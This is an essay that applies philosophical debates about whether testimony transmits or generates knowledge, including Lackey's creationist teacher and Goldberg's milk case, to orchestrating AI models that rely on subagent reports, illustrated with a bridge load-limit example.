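# Whether subagents pass on knowledge or create it when they report to an orchestrating model

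## Subagent reports and the two views of testimony

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone that something is so, where the hearer may believe it because the speaker said it. A stranger who gives directions testifies, and so does a doctor who tells a patient that a test came back negative. As Nick Leonard notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2021), people owe much of what they know about history, science and one another to testimony. The epistemology of testimony studies how this is possible, and one of its standing disputes is whether a speaker must know something for a hearer to learn it from them. On one view, speakers can only pass on knowledge they already have. On the other, a hearer can sometimes come to know something from a speaker who does not know it.

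The same dispute applies to a common way of building AI systems. One language model, the orchestrator, splits a large task into parts and hands them to other model instances, called subagents. Each subagent works on its part and returns a report, and the orchestrator writes the final answer. To save effort, the orchestrator builds on the reports instead of redoing the work behind them. But a subagent may only relay a claim, passing it on without checking it or adding evidence, so a claim can reach the final answer without ever being verified. Can the orchestrator know that such a claim is true, and can it know this even if no earlier source in the chain did?

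### What reaches the orchestrator

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents one version of this arrangement for programmers in *Subagents in the SDK* (an SDK is a software kit for building applications). The main agent starts the exchange by writing a prompt, which is the only content it passes on itself. The subagent normally starts with a fresh context (the context is all the text a model has available as it works, such as instructions, conversation, opened files and search results). It gets its own instructions, the project's standing notes and a list of tools, but not the main agent's conversation or tool results. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put any file path, error message or earlier decision that the subagent needs into the prompt. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

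The subagent then searches, opens files and runs commands, but only its final message returns to the orchestrator. The same is true of forks. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), but its report is often only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If a subagent used 50,000 tokens and returned 1,500, its report would be 3% as long as the material it had worked with.

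This loss is deliberate, because a short report protects the orchestrator's performance. Models recall details less accurately as their context fills up, which engineers call context rot. Anthropic reports that using subagents did substantially better than single agents on complex research tasks. Its *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, where a user can follow a tangent without losing the main thread.

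But suppose a subagent runs six searches. Five find nothing, the sixth finds two pages that disagree, and the subagent reports the figure from the more recent page. The orchestrator receives the figure but doesn't learn about the failed searches, the other page or any doubt about the choice unless the subagent mentions them. More detail can be lost if the orchestrator summarises the report again in its own answer. Anthropic's software scans the subagent's final message for text that imitates system instructions, but not for factual errors. It also marks a report as partial when the subagent ran out of turns, which is one of the few signs the orchestrator gets of how the work went.

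A report can include the provenance of its claims, meaning where each claim came from, what supports it and who relayed it. A developer can ask for this in the prompt, but the architecture does not supply it. A developer who later reads the subagent's messages can find out far more about a claim's history than the orchestrator had when it wrote the answer.

### Knowledge, safety and defeaters

Knowledge can be roughly defined as true, justified, non-accidental belief, where justification means having good grounds. The non-accidental condition goes back to a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier, who showed that a true, well-grounded belief can still fall short of knowledge. For example, someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right has a reasonable, true belief about the time but does not know it. In testimony, the accident can be on the speaker's side. The Internet Encyclopedia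 of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that a hearer may do everything right and still fail to know, because the speaker has no proper connection to the fact. Not everyone accepts every part of the definition. The philosopher Robert Audi, for example, does not think that knowledge requires justification.

Safety is one way to make "non-accidental" more exact. A belief is safe if it is true and could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Suppose a driver in a countryside full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the one real barn and thinks "that is a barn". The belief is true but unsafe, because the driver would have thought the same thing when looking at any of the fakes. This standard example is disputed, since some philosophers think the driver may still know that it is a barn.

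A defeater is a reason that takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have. For example, a driver who trusts a road sign loses that justification on hearing that pranksters have been swapping the signs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Leonard separates psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts the hearer ought to have. If a subagent finds two conflicting pages and reports only one, the orchestrator has no psychological defeater, because the conflict never entered its context. It is less clear whether the orchestrator has a normative defeater, since it had no evidence of a conflict but could have queried the subagent.

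### Transmission, generation and four principles

According to the transmission view, testimony only passes knowledge on. One argument for this view is that nobody can give away what they do not have. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, illustrate this by likening a hearer who relies on an ignorant speaker to a drinker who counts on an equally broke friend to pay the tab. Another argument is based on memory, which gives a person knowledge today only if they already had it earlier. Dummett (1994), in *Testimony and Memory*, held that testimony is closely analogous to memory and is a channel for knowledge, not a source of it. Others have attacked the analogy, and Jennifer Lackey has argued that memory itself can generate knowledge.

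According to the generation view, a hearer can come to know something through a report even if the speaker, or everyone in the chain, did not know it. Lackey and Peter Graham defend this view. Its best-known support is a thought experiment about a creationist teacher who accurately teaches a theory of evolution without believing it.

In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco instead holds that only some testimony distributes knowledge. He compares knowledge to goods in an economy, which someone must produce and someone must distribute. A patient who believes a doctor about a lab result receives knowledge without doing most of the work of finding out, whereas a customer needs some evidence that a used-car salesman is honest before believing him. Delegating to subagents is attractive because, like listening to the doctor, it promises to let the orchestrator know "more while doing less", in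 Greco's phrase. But it is not obvious that a subagent's report is like the doctor's testimony rather than the salesman's.

The dispute turns on four principles, in which *p* stands for any claim.

1. The speaker-knowledge requirement: a hearer can learn *p* from a speaker's word only if that speaker knows *p*.
2. The first-link principle: a hearer can learn *p* through a chain of speakers only if someone earlier in the chain, at least its first member, knew *p*.
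3. The distributed-support principle: a hearer can learn *p* through a chain of speakers only if the materials for knowing *p* exist somewhere in the chain, perhaps spread over several members.
4. The sufficiency principle: if the speaker knows *p* and the hearer has no reason for doubt, the hearer comes to know *p* by believing the speaker.

Angus Ross (1986), Michael Welbourne (1994) and Audi (1997) accepted the speaker-knowledge requirement, the strict form of the transmission view. In a sentence that Graham and Bachman quote, Audi wrote that testimony "transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it".

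Dummett wrote that the first person in the chain must have known *p*, or nobody who got it from that person can know it, which suggests the first-link principle. Leonard lists Paul Faulkner and Elizabeth Fricker as holding the principle too. In Leonard's formulation, the first speaker must know *p* by some means other than testimony, whereas Faulkner requires only that some earlier speaker knew it. If one subagent guesses that *p*, a second checks the guess and a third relays the result, Faulkner's version is satisfied but Leonard's is not, because the second subagent knew *p* and the first did not.

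The distributed-support principle comes from Tyler Burge. According to Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* (2014), Burge defended a first-link principle in 1993 and backed away from it in a 2013 postscript, where he wrote that the hearer's knowledge "resides, collectively, in the antecedent chain". He had in mind such things as mathematical proofs that no individual fully controls. Leonard's notes still list the postscript under the first-link principle. Carter and Nickel worry that it is dogmatic to insist, without some independent reason, that the knowledge must already have been somewhere in the chain before the hearer got it.

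The three necessity claims differ in strength. Applied at every step of a chain, the speaker-knowledge requirement implies that every speaker knew *p*, including the first, so it entails the first-link principle. That principle entails the distributed-support principle, since anyone who knows *p* has the materials for knowing it. A counterexample to the distributed-support principle would therefore refute all three claims, while a counterexample to the speaker-knowledge requirement might refute only that requirement.

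Conversely, the sufficiency principle holds that if the speaker knows what they say, the hearer comes to know it too. C. A. J. Coady and Gareth Evans endorsed versions of it, and Timothy Williamson qualified his with "in normal circumstances". Graham's *Transferring Knowledge* states it with the conditions that the speaker is sincere and that the hearer is justified in accepting the statement. One can reject this principle and keep the necessity claims, but Graham and Bachman see a connection: if the speaker's knowledge is not enough, whatever else the hearer needs might be enough even when the speaker lacks knowledge.

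Philosophers have not settled whether testimony only passes on knowledge or can also create it. In *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, Jäger and Shackel (2025) argue on formal grounds that a speaker's knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a hearer to gain knowledge from testimony, and they describe the debate over counterexamples as "in limbo".

### Four reports of a bridge's load limit

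Suppose an orchestrator is planning a route for a heavy lorry and needs the load limit of a bridge on the way. It asks a subagent, which correctly reports in a single sentence that the limit is 18 tonnes. The case has four versions, each with a different subagent.

- Subagent A finds the inspection report of the engineer who assessed the bridge, and relays the figure.
- Subagent B finds the figure on a web page of unknown origin, and relays it.
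- Subagent C looks nothing up and states the figure from its trained memory, meaning whatever its training on large amounts of text left in it.
- Subagent D finds no stated limit anywhere, and calculates one from tables of the bridge's dimensions and the strength of its materials.

The four runs are separate, so the orchestrator never sees the reports together and cannot treat their agreement as evidence. In each run, the sentence is true, the orchestrator accepts it, and nothing in its context counts against it. Which of the subagents gives the orchestrator knowledge of the load limit?

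When applied to a model here, "knows" is a provisional term for whatever state of the model plays the role that true, justified, non-accidental belief plays in a person. Whether models can know or testify at all is a separate question.

With that allowance, A looks like the easiest case. The engineer knew the limit, so the chain satisfies the first-link principle. Whether A meets the strict requirement depends on A itself, which copied a number without checking anything. People who read a sound report in good faith ordinarily count as knowing what is in it, and perhaps A does too. B also copied a number, but from a web page whose author may have taken it from the engineer or made it up. If the author knew the limit, B's chain satisfies the first-link principle too, although B had no way to tell. B's report may still not be safe, because B might easily have landed on a page with the wrong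 number and relayed that instead.

C is harder to classify. Some of the texts in its training data may have stated the limit, and some of their writers may have known it, but it is unclear whether C's answer is the end of a chain of testimony or who the first link would be. The people who compiled the tables D used knew the dimensions and the strengths, but perhaps nobody had ever worked out the limit. If D counts as knowing the result of its calculation, D is the first link, and the chain meets even the strict requirement. Otherwise, nobody knew the limit before the orchestrator received it, and only the distributed-support principle allows that the orchestrator learned it.

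The orchestrator's context is the same, word for word, in all four runs. If the orchestrator knows the limit in only some of them, the difference must lie in events outside its context. Anyone who thinks a hearer's knowledge depends only on the information the hearer has will conclude that the orchestrator knows the limit in all four runs or in none. Choosing between these answers requires deciding which of the principles are true. Philosophers have mostly tried to do that by testing the principles against imagined speakers.

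## Thought experiments in which the speaker does not believe the claim

A speaker has a belief gap when they have all the evidence needed to know a claim but do not believe it. Most philosophers hold that knowledge requires belief, so such a speaker does not know the claim they pass on. If a hearer can still come to know it from them, even in one genuine case, the speaker-knowledge requirement is false, because it allows no exceptions. *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge* (Yu, 2026) lists what such a case needs: the hearer got the belief through testimony, the hearer knows the claim, and the speaker does not. Critics have challenged the best-known cases on all three points.

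### The creationist teacher and the skipped link

Jennifer Lackey published her case of the creationist teacher in 1999 and revised it in 2008. In the later version, Stella, a devout fourth-grade teacher, believes in creationism and therefore thinks that evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution and that her own view rests on faith alone. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she uses reliable library sources to prepare reliable notes. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, without mentioning her own opinion, and the pupils believe her.

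Lackey concludes that the pupils know this fact about human evolution and Stella does not. Yu points out that if the pupils did not know it, what children learn at school would depend on each teacher's private convictions, even when those convictions make no difference to the lesson.

Paul Faulkner accepted Lackey's verdict on Stella and the pupils, but denied that anyone had created knowledge. The scientists and textbook authors behind the lesson knew that humans evolved. According to Faulkner, Stella is the source of the pupils' belief, but someone further up the chain is the source of their knowledge. Graham (2006) also argued, in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, that Lackey's case fails against the orthodox view, although he thinks testimony can generate knowledge. Graham and Bachman say that the knowledge "only skips a link".

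This reply limits what the case proves. If the pupils know, the speaker-knowledge requirement is false, but the first-link principle survives. But the reply does not show that the pupils know *because* the textbook authors knew. Carter and Nickel explain that, on Lackey's account, the pupils know because Stella's statements are reliable, and they inherit nothing from anyone further back. Both accounts fit the creationist teacher case equally well. Choosing between them requires a case in which the speaker's statement is just as reliable but the speaker's sources did not know the claim.

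### A fact that no one knew before

Graham described a creationist, Mr. Jones, who teaches second grade at a school that requires him to teach evolution. To teach it well, he has acquired a sophisticated understanding of fossils. On a field trip he discovers a fossil, correctly works out that it comes from a long-extinct creature, and tells the children that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, partly because he doesn't think the earth is that old. But given his understanding of the theory and his commitment to teaching it, he would not easily have told them this if it were false.

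No textbook author knew anything about this creature. If the children know that it lived there, they are the first people who do, so they cannot have got the knowledge from someone earlier in the chain. The first-link principle is then false, even in Faulkner's weaker version. Burge responds by falling back on the distributed-support principle.

Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, gives a simpler case, with no school or scientific theory. René, a French philosopher, is convinced that an evil demon has created the illusion of an external world. He can see a football match over a wall, and he accurately describes every move to John, who is too short to see it. René thinks that both the match and John are illusions, yet John seems to learn how his team is doing.

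Horvath also noticed that such stories are persuasive because they give someone a reliable source, such as René's excellent eyesight or Stella's library sources. Without these details, readers would have little reason to think that anyone had learned anything. He therefore formulated a weaker principle, on which someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source for the claim other than testimony, whether or not they believed what it showed. He goes on to attack this principle too, using a different kind of case. A belief gap can't refute a principle of this sort, because a speaker with a belief gap has everything needed for knowledge except the belief. For the same reason, the cases of Mr. Jones and René don't refute the distributed-support principle.

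### Removing every believer from the chain

Carter and Nickel worried that a critic might doubt whether anyone could learn from Mr. Jones's reading of a fossil, because he is not a practising scientist and does not follow valid scientific methods. They first considered replacing him with Bella, a post-doctoral researcher who is also a creationist. Bella finds a remarkable collection of fossils and writes a report stating that, by scientific standards, they prove that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She shows the report only to Stella, who tells her class, though neither Bella nor Stella believes the claim.

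The overdetermination objection is that the claim is already common knowledge, so Stella has more than one sufficient source. She may have heard about human evolution from Bella, but she could also have got it from any introductory science book, written by people who knew it. Stella's lesson therefore has a knowledgeable source after all. The objection succeeds against the post-doc case but not against Mr. Jones, since no book mentions his fossil. In this respect the post-doc case, though newer, is weaker than the one it was meant to improve.

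Carter and Nickel's final version, which they call the grant scholars, combines a new fact with expert witnesses. A physical theory predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and observing it would be strong evidence against a certain religious doctrine. A religious foundation gives generous, unconditional grants to three brilliant physicists who hold that doctrine and expect to show that the particle does not appear. One of them observes it and submits a paper to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the two most qualified referees, the other two physicists, who repeat the experiment, get the same result and recommend the paper. Stella then teaches the result in an optional high-school physics course. Neither she nor any of the three physicists believes it. In a footnote, Carter and Nickel make the editor of the journal religious too.

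The overdetermination objection does not apply here, because no older book reports the particle. Carter and Nickel grant that Stella also relies on the scientific community, which trusts papers in *Nature*, but they argue that the community has no first-hand knowledge of the particle either.

A defender of the first-link principle cannot save it by adding a believer who joins the chain only after the discovery. Suppose a copy editor at *Nature* believes the paper before Stella reads it. If the copy editor comes to know from it that the particle exists, the copy editor has learned this from physicists who did not know it, which is another counterexample. The defender has to claim instead that the pupils do not know, that one of the physicists believed the result after all, or that the case is not one of testimony.

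Carter and Nickel think many cases will fit this pattern, especially in science and law, where a speaker's personal standards of evidence can differ from the official ones. Their courtroom example is less convincing. In a variation on *The Brothers Karamazov*, Katerina testifies at the trial of her fiancé, Dmitri, who has killed his father. She cannot believe he is guilty, but when a lawyer asks, she agrees that the evidence suggests it. A spectator who has just walked in believes her. But the spectator learns only that the evidence suggests Dmitri's guilt, and Katerina may well believe that herself.

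### Audi's dilemma

Robert Audi objected to the teacher cases, arguing that the teacher does not create knowledge by testimony alone. If the pupils rely only on her word, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false, and so her statements are unsafe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, they trust "someone who will deceive them when job retention requires it". If they also have reason to think that teachers at this school teach only what is true, they may know, but their knowledge rests partly on what they know about the school, so it isn't purely testimonial.

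Carter and Nickel answer the charge of unsafety with the grant scholars case, in which Stella's course is optional and she chooses its contents, so nobody requires her to teach the result. This works for their case. Lackey's own revision also helps. In her 1999 version, the teacher covers evolution because the school requires it, but in the 2008 version, Stella covers it because the evidence supports it, so she would not teach just anything.

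The charge also does not always hold against the 1999 teacher. An obedient teacher makes her pupils' beliefs unsafe only if the school could easily have required her to teach something false. If the curriculum has followed mainstream science for decades, her obedience keeps the lesson accurate. But Audi is right about a school whose board came within one vote of requiring creationism, because its pupils were lucky to be taught the truth.

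Another reason the encyclopedia gives for doubting that the pupils know is that they would be startled to discover that their teacher, Stella, rejected her own lesson, as guests would be if their host refused to eat the meal. But a host may refuse because of a religious fast, which is no evidence against the food. Similarly, if the pupils also learned that Stella disbelieves the lesson because of her faith and accepts that the evidence supports it, they would have little reason to give up what she taught them.

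Carter and Nickel adopt Graham's reply to the claim that knowledge of the school makes the pupils' knowledge impure. Nearly all pupils assume that their teachers generally teach the truth. If that assumption disqualified them, almost nothing learned in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge, although classrooms are a standard example of where people acquire it. Graham and Bachman also compare a child who simply relies on a teacher who does know with a child who has exactly the same thoughts but is listening to Mr. Jones. The difference in the teachers' beliefs does not change what goes on in the children's minds, so if the first child relies on the speaker and not on an inference about schools, the second does too.

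These replies succeed, and the objection from background knowledge would matter less for an orchestrator in any case. It concedes that the hearer knows, and disputes only whether testimony deserves all the credit. An orchestrator that needs the load limit of a bridge has the same use for the knowledge under either description. (Sebastian Kletzl has raised a separate doubt about whether Stella testifies to evolution at all or only reports what others say.)

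### A subagent whose own answer differs

A language model can be in a position similar to Stella's. Suppose a model's training data contained an outdated load limit for the bridge. Asked directly, with no documents in its context, the model answers 12 tonnes. Working as a subagent, the same model opens the engineer's inspection report and reports the 18 tonnes given there. If we treat its direct answer as its belief, the subagent has reported something it does not believe. The engineer knew the limit, so Faulkner's reply applies, and the orchestrating model gets the engineer's knowledge through a subagent that lacks it.

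Subagent D, which calculated the limit from tables, is a counterpart of Mr. Jones if we suppose that nobody had worked out the limit before. D has instructions to report whatever the tables imply, so it reports 18 tonnes, although the model still answers 12 when asked directly. If the orchestrator comes to know the limit, it is the first in the chain to do so. Two more instances could repeat the calculation, like the referees at *Nature*, although copies of one model may make the same mistakes.

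Stella still disbelieves the claim after reading all the evidence, but a subagent might not. With the inspection report in its context, the model may answer 18 when asked directly. In that case it has changed its answer, and there is no gap between what it believes and what it reports. A tester could check by asking the subagent, after it has read the report, what limit the document gives and what the bridge's actual limit is. Answers of 18 and 12 would resemble Stella's position. If the model answers 12 only in a fresh context, it is less clear what the subagent believes, because the 12 comes from the model as trained and the 18 from the model as it worked on this task.

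A further difference matters more in practice. Stella's disbelief comes from her faith and René's from a theory about a demon. Neither is evidence against the claim, so Stella's pupils lose no evidence about evolution when she keeps quiet about her faith. A model's contrary answer, however, may come from texts that were correct. Perhaps the authorities lowered the limit to 12 tonnes after the engineer's inspection, and the model's training data included the announcement. The subagent's own answer would then be a defeater, a reason to doubt the document, and the orchestrator would lose it if the report left it out.

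Audi's worry about obedience also applies to subagents. A subagent told to report what its source states will do so whether or not the source is right. Its reports are therefore only as safe as the way it or the orchestrator got that source.

### Choosing a source and copying one

The case of the creationist teacher does not justify every subagent that passes on a claim it did not verify. Stella has not examined bones to verify human evolution, but she went to a library, competently chose reliable books and prepared her notes from them. A subagent that copies a number from the first page it finds has taken no such care in choosing its source.

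Carter and Nickel describe a speaker who only relays. Rupert has laryngitis and cannot get his laptop online, so he writes down some questions and has his eight-year-old son, Ian, phone the internet provider. Ian repeats the answers without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the connection. Rupert seems to have learned what to do from a boy who did not know it. Carter and Nickel allow defenders of the speaker-knowledge requirement to set this case aside as hearsay, because Ian works more like a voice-message machine than a witness. But the case also shows that the listener can supply the competence a relay lacks, since Rupert chose whom to call. If Ian had dialled a random number and repeated a stranger's advice, Rupert would not have known how to fix the connection, even if the advice happened to be right.

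Subagent A in the bridge example relayed the figure from the engineer's inspection report, and how closely it resembles Stella depends on how it came to use that report. If A looked for an inspection report because such documents are good evidence of load limits, and passed over weaker pages, it did much the same as Stella. The orchestrator could then learn the limit from A even if the model's own answer was 12 tonnes. If A just took the top search result, it was lucky, and with a slightly different search it might have relayed a figure from a forum. If the orchestrator put the report's file path in the prompt, then the orchestrator chose the source, as Rupert did, and A only had to copy the number accurately. This is the only case in which the orchestrator's own context contains the reason for using the report.

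Subagent B took its figure from a web page of unknown origin. Even if the page's author had copied the figure correctly from the engineer, B chose the page arbitrarily, and the engineer's knowledge does not make up for that. The first-link principle gives only the minimum a hearer needs. Stella is a good informant although she disbelieves what she teaches. B may have no such belief gap, since the model may answer 18 tonnes to every question about the bridge. It is still a poor informant because of how it chose the page.

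If subagent D's tables are accurate and it applies the right formula correctly, the orchestrator can learn the bridge's limit from D's report even if D's training favours a different answer, just as the children learned from Mr. Jones despite his creationism. But Carter and Nickel's doubt about Mr. Jones applies to D too. If D used a formula for the wrong type of bridge and reached 18 tonnes only because a second error cancelled the first, the report is true by accident and the orchestrator does not know the limit.

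### What intuitions about these cases can establish

Philosophers who use these cases rely on readers to agree that the hearer knows the claim and that the speaker does not. In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri tested the judgment about the speaker in four online experiments with US residents. He used a version of Stella's story, as well as Lackey's story of a distraught doctor. The doctor knows that all the evidence is against a link between vaccines and autism, but he stops believing that there is no link after his daughter is diagnosed with autism shortly after a vaccination. When a patient's parents ask, he still tells them that there is no link, because he has a duty to tell them what is most likely true.

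Of the 150 people who read about Stella, 81% agreed at least somewhat that, "at least on some level", she believes, knows or recognises that modern humans evolved. Each person was asked about only one of the three verbs. Of the 99 people who read about the doctor, 89% agreed that on some level he believes or knows what he tells the parents. If these majorities are right, both speakers believe what they say on some level, and the stories do not count against the speaker-knowledge requirement.

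Turri had removed the sentences in which Lackey states outright that the speakers neither believe nor know what they assert. Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, objects that this left out an essential part of the stories, and that it is unclear what believing something "on some level" means. Turri's other two experiments partly address these objections. When he dropped "on some level", agreement about the doctor fell to 73% of 51 people. When he kept the phrase but added that the doctor does not believe there is no connection, 80% of 50 people still attributed the belief to him and 74% attributed knowledge. Gaszczyk finds it strange that participants contradicted the story and predicts that, without the phrase, only slightly more than half would attribute knowledge. But in the experiment without the phrase, the average rating for knowledge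 was 4.28 out of 6, slightly above the 4.12 for belief. Turri did not run a version that both stated the disbelief and dropped the phrase, so Gaszczyk's prediction could still be right for that version.

A defender of Lackey can reply that it doesn't matter how most people picture Stella. The speaker-knowledge requirement is supposed to hold without exception, so a single possible Stella who truly lacks the belief would refute it. The logic is correct, but the argument also depends on the judgment that this Stella's pupils know, and readers may have reached it while picturing a teacher who believes the lesson on some level. Turri argues that a stipulation cannot simply stop people from assuming that speakers believe what they assert. He did not ask participants in his experiments whether the pupils or the parents gained knowledge, so his results leave open whether readers would change their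 minds about the hearers if they took the speaker's disbelief seriously. The same difficulty applies to the grant scholars, since many readers may find it hard to imagine three physicists who observe a particle and do not believe in it at all.

A reader who accepts both judgments has good reason to reject the speaker-knowledge requirement, and either the Mr. Jones case or the physicists case gives that reader good reason to reject the first-link principle too. For subagents, this implies only that if a report comes from a competent choice of sources or a sound calculation, the subagent's contrary answer need not prevent the orchestrator from gaining knowledge. The stories give no evidence that any actual subagent meets this condition, because the reliability of the library books and Mr. Jones's understanding of fossils are stipulated. To measure how reliable D's calculations are, someone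 would have to give it the tables for many bridges whose limits engineers already know and count its errors.

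## Thought experiments in which the speaker lacks more than belief, or knows and still fails to inform

The creationist teacher and Mr. Jones have all the evidence they need and lack only the belief. Other imagined speakers have a defeater for their own justification, cannot exclude an alternative, or hold a belief that is a guess or false. If hearers can learn from them too, the speaker-knowledge requirement fails for reasons other than the speaker's lack of belief. In still other cases, the speaker knows the claim and tells the truth, but the hearer seems not to gain knowledge. These cases count against the sufficiency principle.

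### A doubt that stays with the speaker

In Jennifer Lackey's case of the persistent believer, a neurosurgeon tells Millicent that implants in her brain have made her eyesight unreliable. Her eyesight is normal, but she has good reason to believe the surgeon, and does. She still trusts what she sees. After leaving the surgeon's office, she is the only person to see a badger in a field, and she tells her friend Bradley about it without mentioning what the surgeon said. Bradley has good reason to trust her and believes her.

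According to Lackey, Millicent does not know that there was a badger, because what the surgeon told her is a defeater. Bradley has no such defeater, so he can know. Millicent's eyesight works perfectly well, and only a doubt that she did not pass on kept her from knowing. Since nobody else saw the badger, the case also counts against the first-link principle.

Graham and Bachman report that Elizabeth Fricker and Paul Faulkner reject such cases on general grounds. Fricker and Faulkner hold that anyone who takes a speaker's word believes that the speaker knows. Bradley's belief would then rest on a falsehood, and on their theory nobody gains knowledge that way. Graham and Bachman answer that people clearly can gain knowledge from a falsehood. For example, a host who miscounts 52 guests as 53 still knows that 100 chairs are enough.

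The verdict on Bradley holds if the surgeon could not easily have damaged Millicent's sight. If the operation only narrowly succeeded, she might easily have been hallucinating, and she would have reported her hallucinations to Bradley just as confidently.

A subagent can be in Millicent's position. Suppose it looks up the bridge's load limit in a database, and an outdated notice in its context warns that the database is corrupt. The subagent ignores the notice and reports 18 tonnes, so the orchestrator gets the correct figure without seeing the warning. But a subagent that ignores a mistaken warning would probably ignore a correct one too, so the orchestrator learns the limit only if the database could not easily have been corrupt. The subagent could pass on the warning in one sentence, and the orchestrator could then check whether it was current.

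### Knowledge that the hearer adds

In Graham's case, Judy and Trudy are identical-looking twins who work in a library. Susan knows Judy but has never heard of Trudy and would mistake her for Judy. She sees Judy knock over a statue. Bill, in the next section, hears the crash while looking straight at Trudy. He phones Susan, who tells him that Judy did it. Susan does not know who it was, because Trudy could easily have done it and Susan would still have said "Judy". Bill can tell the twins apart and knows that it was not Trudy, so once Susan answers, he seems to know that it was Judy. Graham and Bachman add that he can know this without consciously thinking about Trudy.

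It is hard to deny that Bill knows, but critics can dispute whether he knows by testimony. Madison's *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony* distinguishes a strict conception of testimonial belief, on which the belief's status as knowledge must depend only on the testimony, from a liberal one, on which it may depend partly on something else. Bill's belief does not qualify on the strict conception, but on the liberal one, cases like his are easy to construct. In one by Charlie Pelling, a friend phones to say that he can see a red barn in an area full of fakes, and the hearer knows that someone has repainted all the fakes blue.

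The Judy and Trudy case therefore refutes the speaker-knowledge requirement only if the requirement covers beliefs that rest partly on testimony. The case also raises a problem for the distributed-support principle. Burge located the materials for knowledge in the part of the chain before the hearer, but Bill's view of Trudy is not there. A defender of the principle has to either count the hearer as part of the chain or say that the principle applies only to what the testimony contributes.

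This case is the most realistic one for agent teams, because an orchestrator often has results that a subagent lacks. Suppose the county has two bridges called Mill Bridge. A subagent knows of only one, finds a page that gives the limit of "Mill Bridge" as 18 tonnes, and reports the figure. It might easily have found the page for the other bridge instead, so it does not know that 18 tonnes is the right limit. But another subagent has already told the orchestrator that the other Mill Bridge has a limit of 7 tonnes. The orchestrator can therefore rule out a mix-up between the bridges and know that 18 tonnes is the right limit, even though the subagent that reported it does not.

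This works only if the orchestrator would have used the other result. If Trudy had knocked over the statue, Bill would have seen her do it and rejected Susan's answer. Similarly, the orchestrator must be disposed to question a report of 7 tonnes, since that is the limit of the wrong bridge. If it would have copied any number it received, having the second report in its context gives no protection.

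### A bystander who says nothing

Goldberg (2005), in *Testimonial knowledge through unsafe testimony*, proposed a case in which a third person supplies the safeguard against error that the speaker lacks. Every morning Frank pours away any leftover milk and puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. Mary and her son Sonny, who are staying with him, don't know about this habit. Mary sees the carton and tells Sonny that there is milk in the fridge. She is right only because Frank failed to empty the carton today. Frank is in the kitchen and would have corrected her at once if it had been empty. Mary could easily have said something false, but Sonny could not easily have been left with a false belief, because Frank was listening.

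Lackey and Pelling reply that when Sonny first believes Mary, his belief is unsafe because Frank has not yet had a chance to react. A moment later it may be safe, but then it depends partly on Frank and is not purely testimonial. Madison accepts this dilemma and adds that Frank's presence protects Mary as much as Sonny, because she would have withdrawn a false statement. Graham and Bachman likewise suggest that Mary and Sonny both come to know once Frank has let the statement pass. The objection that Mary also comes to know is the most damaging, because if she knows by the time Sonny does, the case is no counterexample.

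The counterpart in an agent team is a reviewing agent that checks every report, blocks the false ones and otherwise says nothing. The objection about timing doesn't apply if the reviewer reads each report before the orchestrator does. The objection about Mary doesn't apply either, because the subagent has usually finished its run by then, so it can't learn anything from the reviewer's correction or silence, or withdraw its report. The orchestrator can therefore end up knowing the load limit although the subagent only guessed it. A defender of transmission can still point out that the reviewer knows the limit, as Frank knows about the milk, though neither tells anyone.

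The reviewer must be able to recognise the errors in question. A scan for imitated system instructions, like the one in Anthropic's software, would not catch a wrong load limit. Silence is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the reviewer approves or that it has crashed.

Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, describes a hearer who believes almost everything he is told but has a guardian angel that blocks every falsehood. His beliefs are reliable as long as the angel stays, but without it he is easily duped. Fricker therefore thinks a hearer is better equipped if he can filter out false reports himself, since he can then cope in a wider range of surroundings. An orchestrator that accepts everything its reviewer lets through has the same weakness. If a developer removes the reviewer, the orchestrator's context may not show the change.

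### Lucky geography and cancelling errors

Pelling agreed with Goldberg that a safe belief can come from an unsafe statement, but offered a different example. Farmer Fred worries constantly about trespassers. He hears a rustle in the bushes, jumps to the conclusion that it is Randy, and shouts that Randy is trespassing. A wild animal could easily have made the noise, but it is Randy, who hears the shout and believes it. Fred's land extends much further than his voice carries, so Randy could hear him only if he was on it. Although Fred was guessing, Randy could not easily have formed a false belief by believing him.

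Madison objects that if Randy's belief rests only on Fred's words, it is unsafe, because Fred could have shouted them near the boundary and reached someone outside. If the belief also rests on where the two men are standing and how loudly Fred shouts, it may be safe but is not purely testimonial. The first half of this objection works only if Fred might easily have been near the boundary, and Pelling can stipulate that he was not. The second half relies on a standard that Madison ends up recommending against, since every hearer depends on favourable surroundings and the standard may therefore rule out all testimonial knowledge.

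A simpler doubt is that knowledge requires more than safety. Randy has accepted an agitated man's guess without noticing what makes it trustworthy, which is that he can hear it. One can reasonably say that his belief is safe but not knowledge. Graham and Bachman count the case among those that the distributed-support principle does not easily cover. Nobody in the chain had good grounds for the claim, so if Randy knows, the case counts against even that principle. But whether he knows is too uncertain for the case to refute it.

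The farmer has almost no realistic counterpart among subagents. If a subagent guessed that its connection to the orchestrator was working and reported this, the report could arrive only if it were true. But a report about a bridge could arrive even if it were false.

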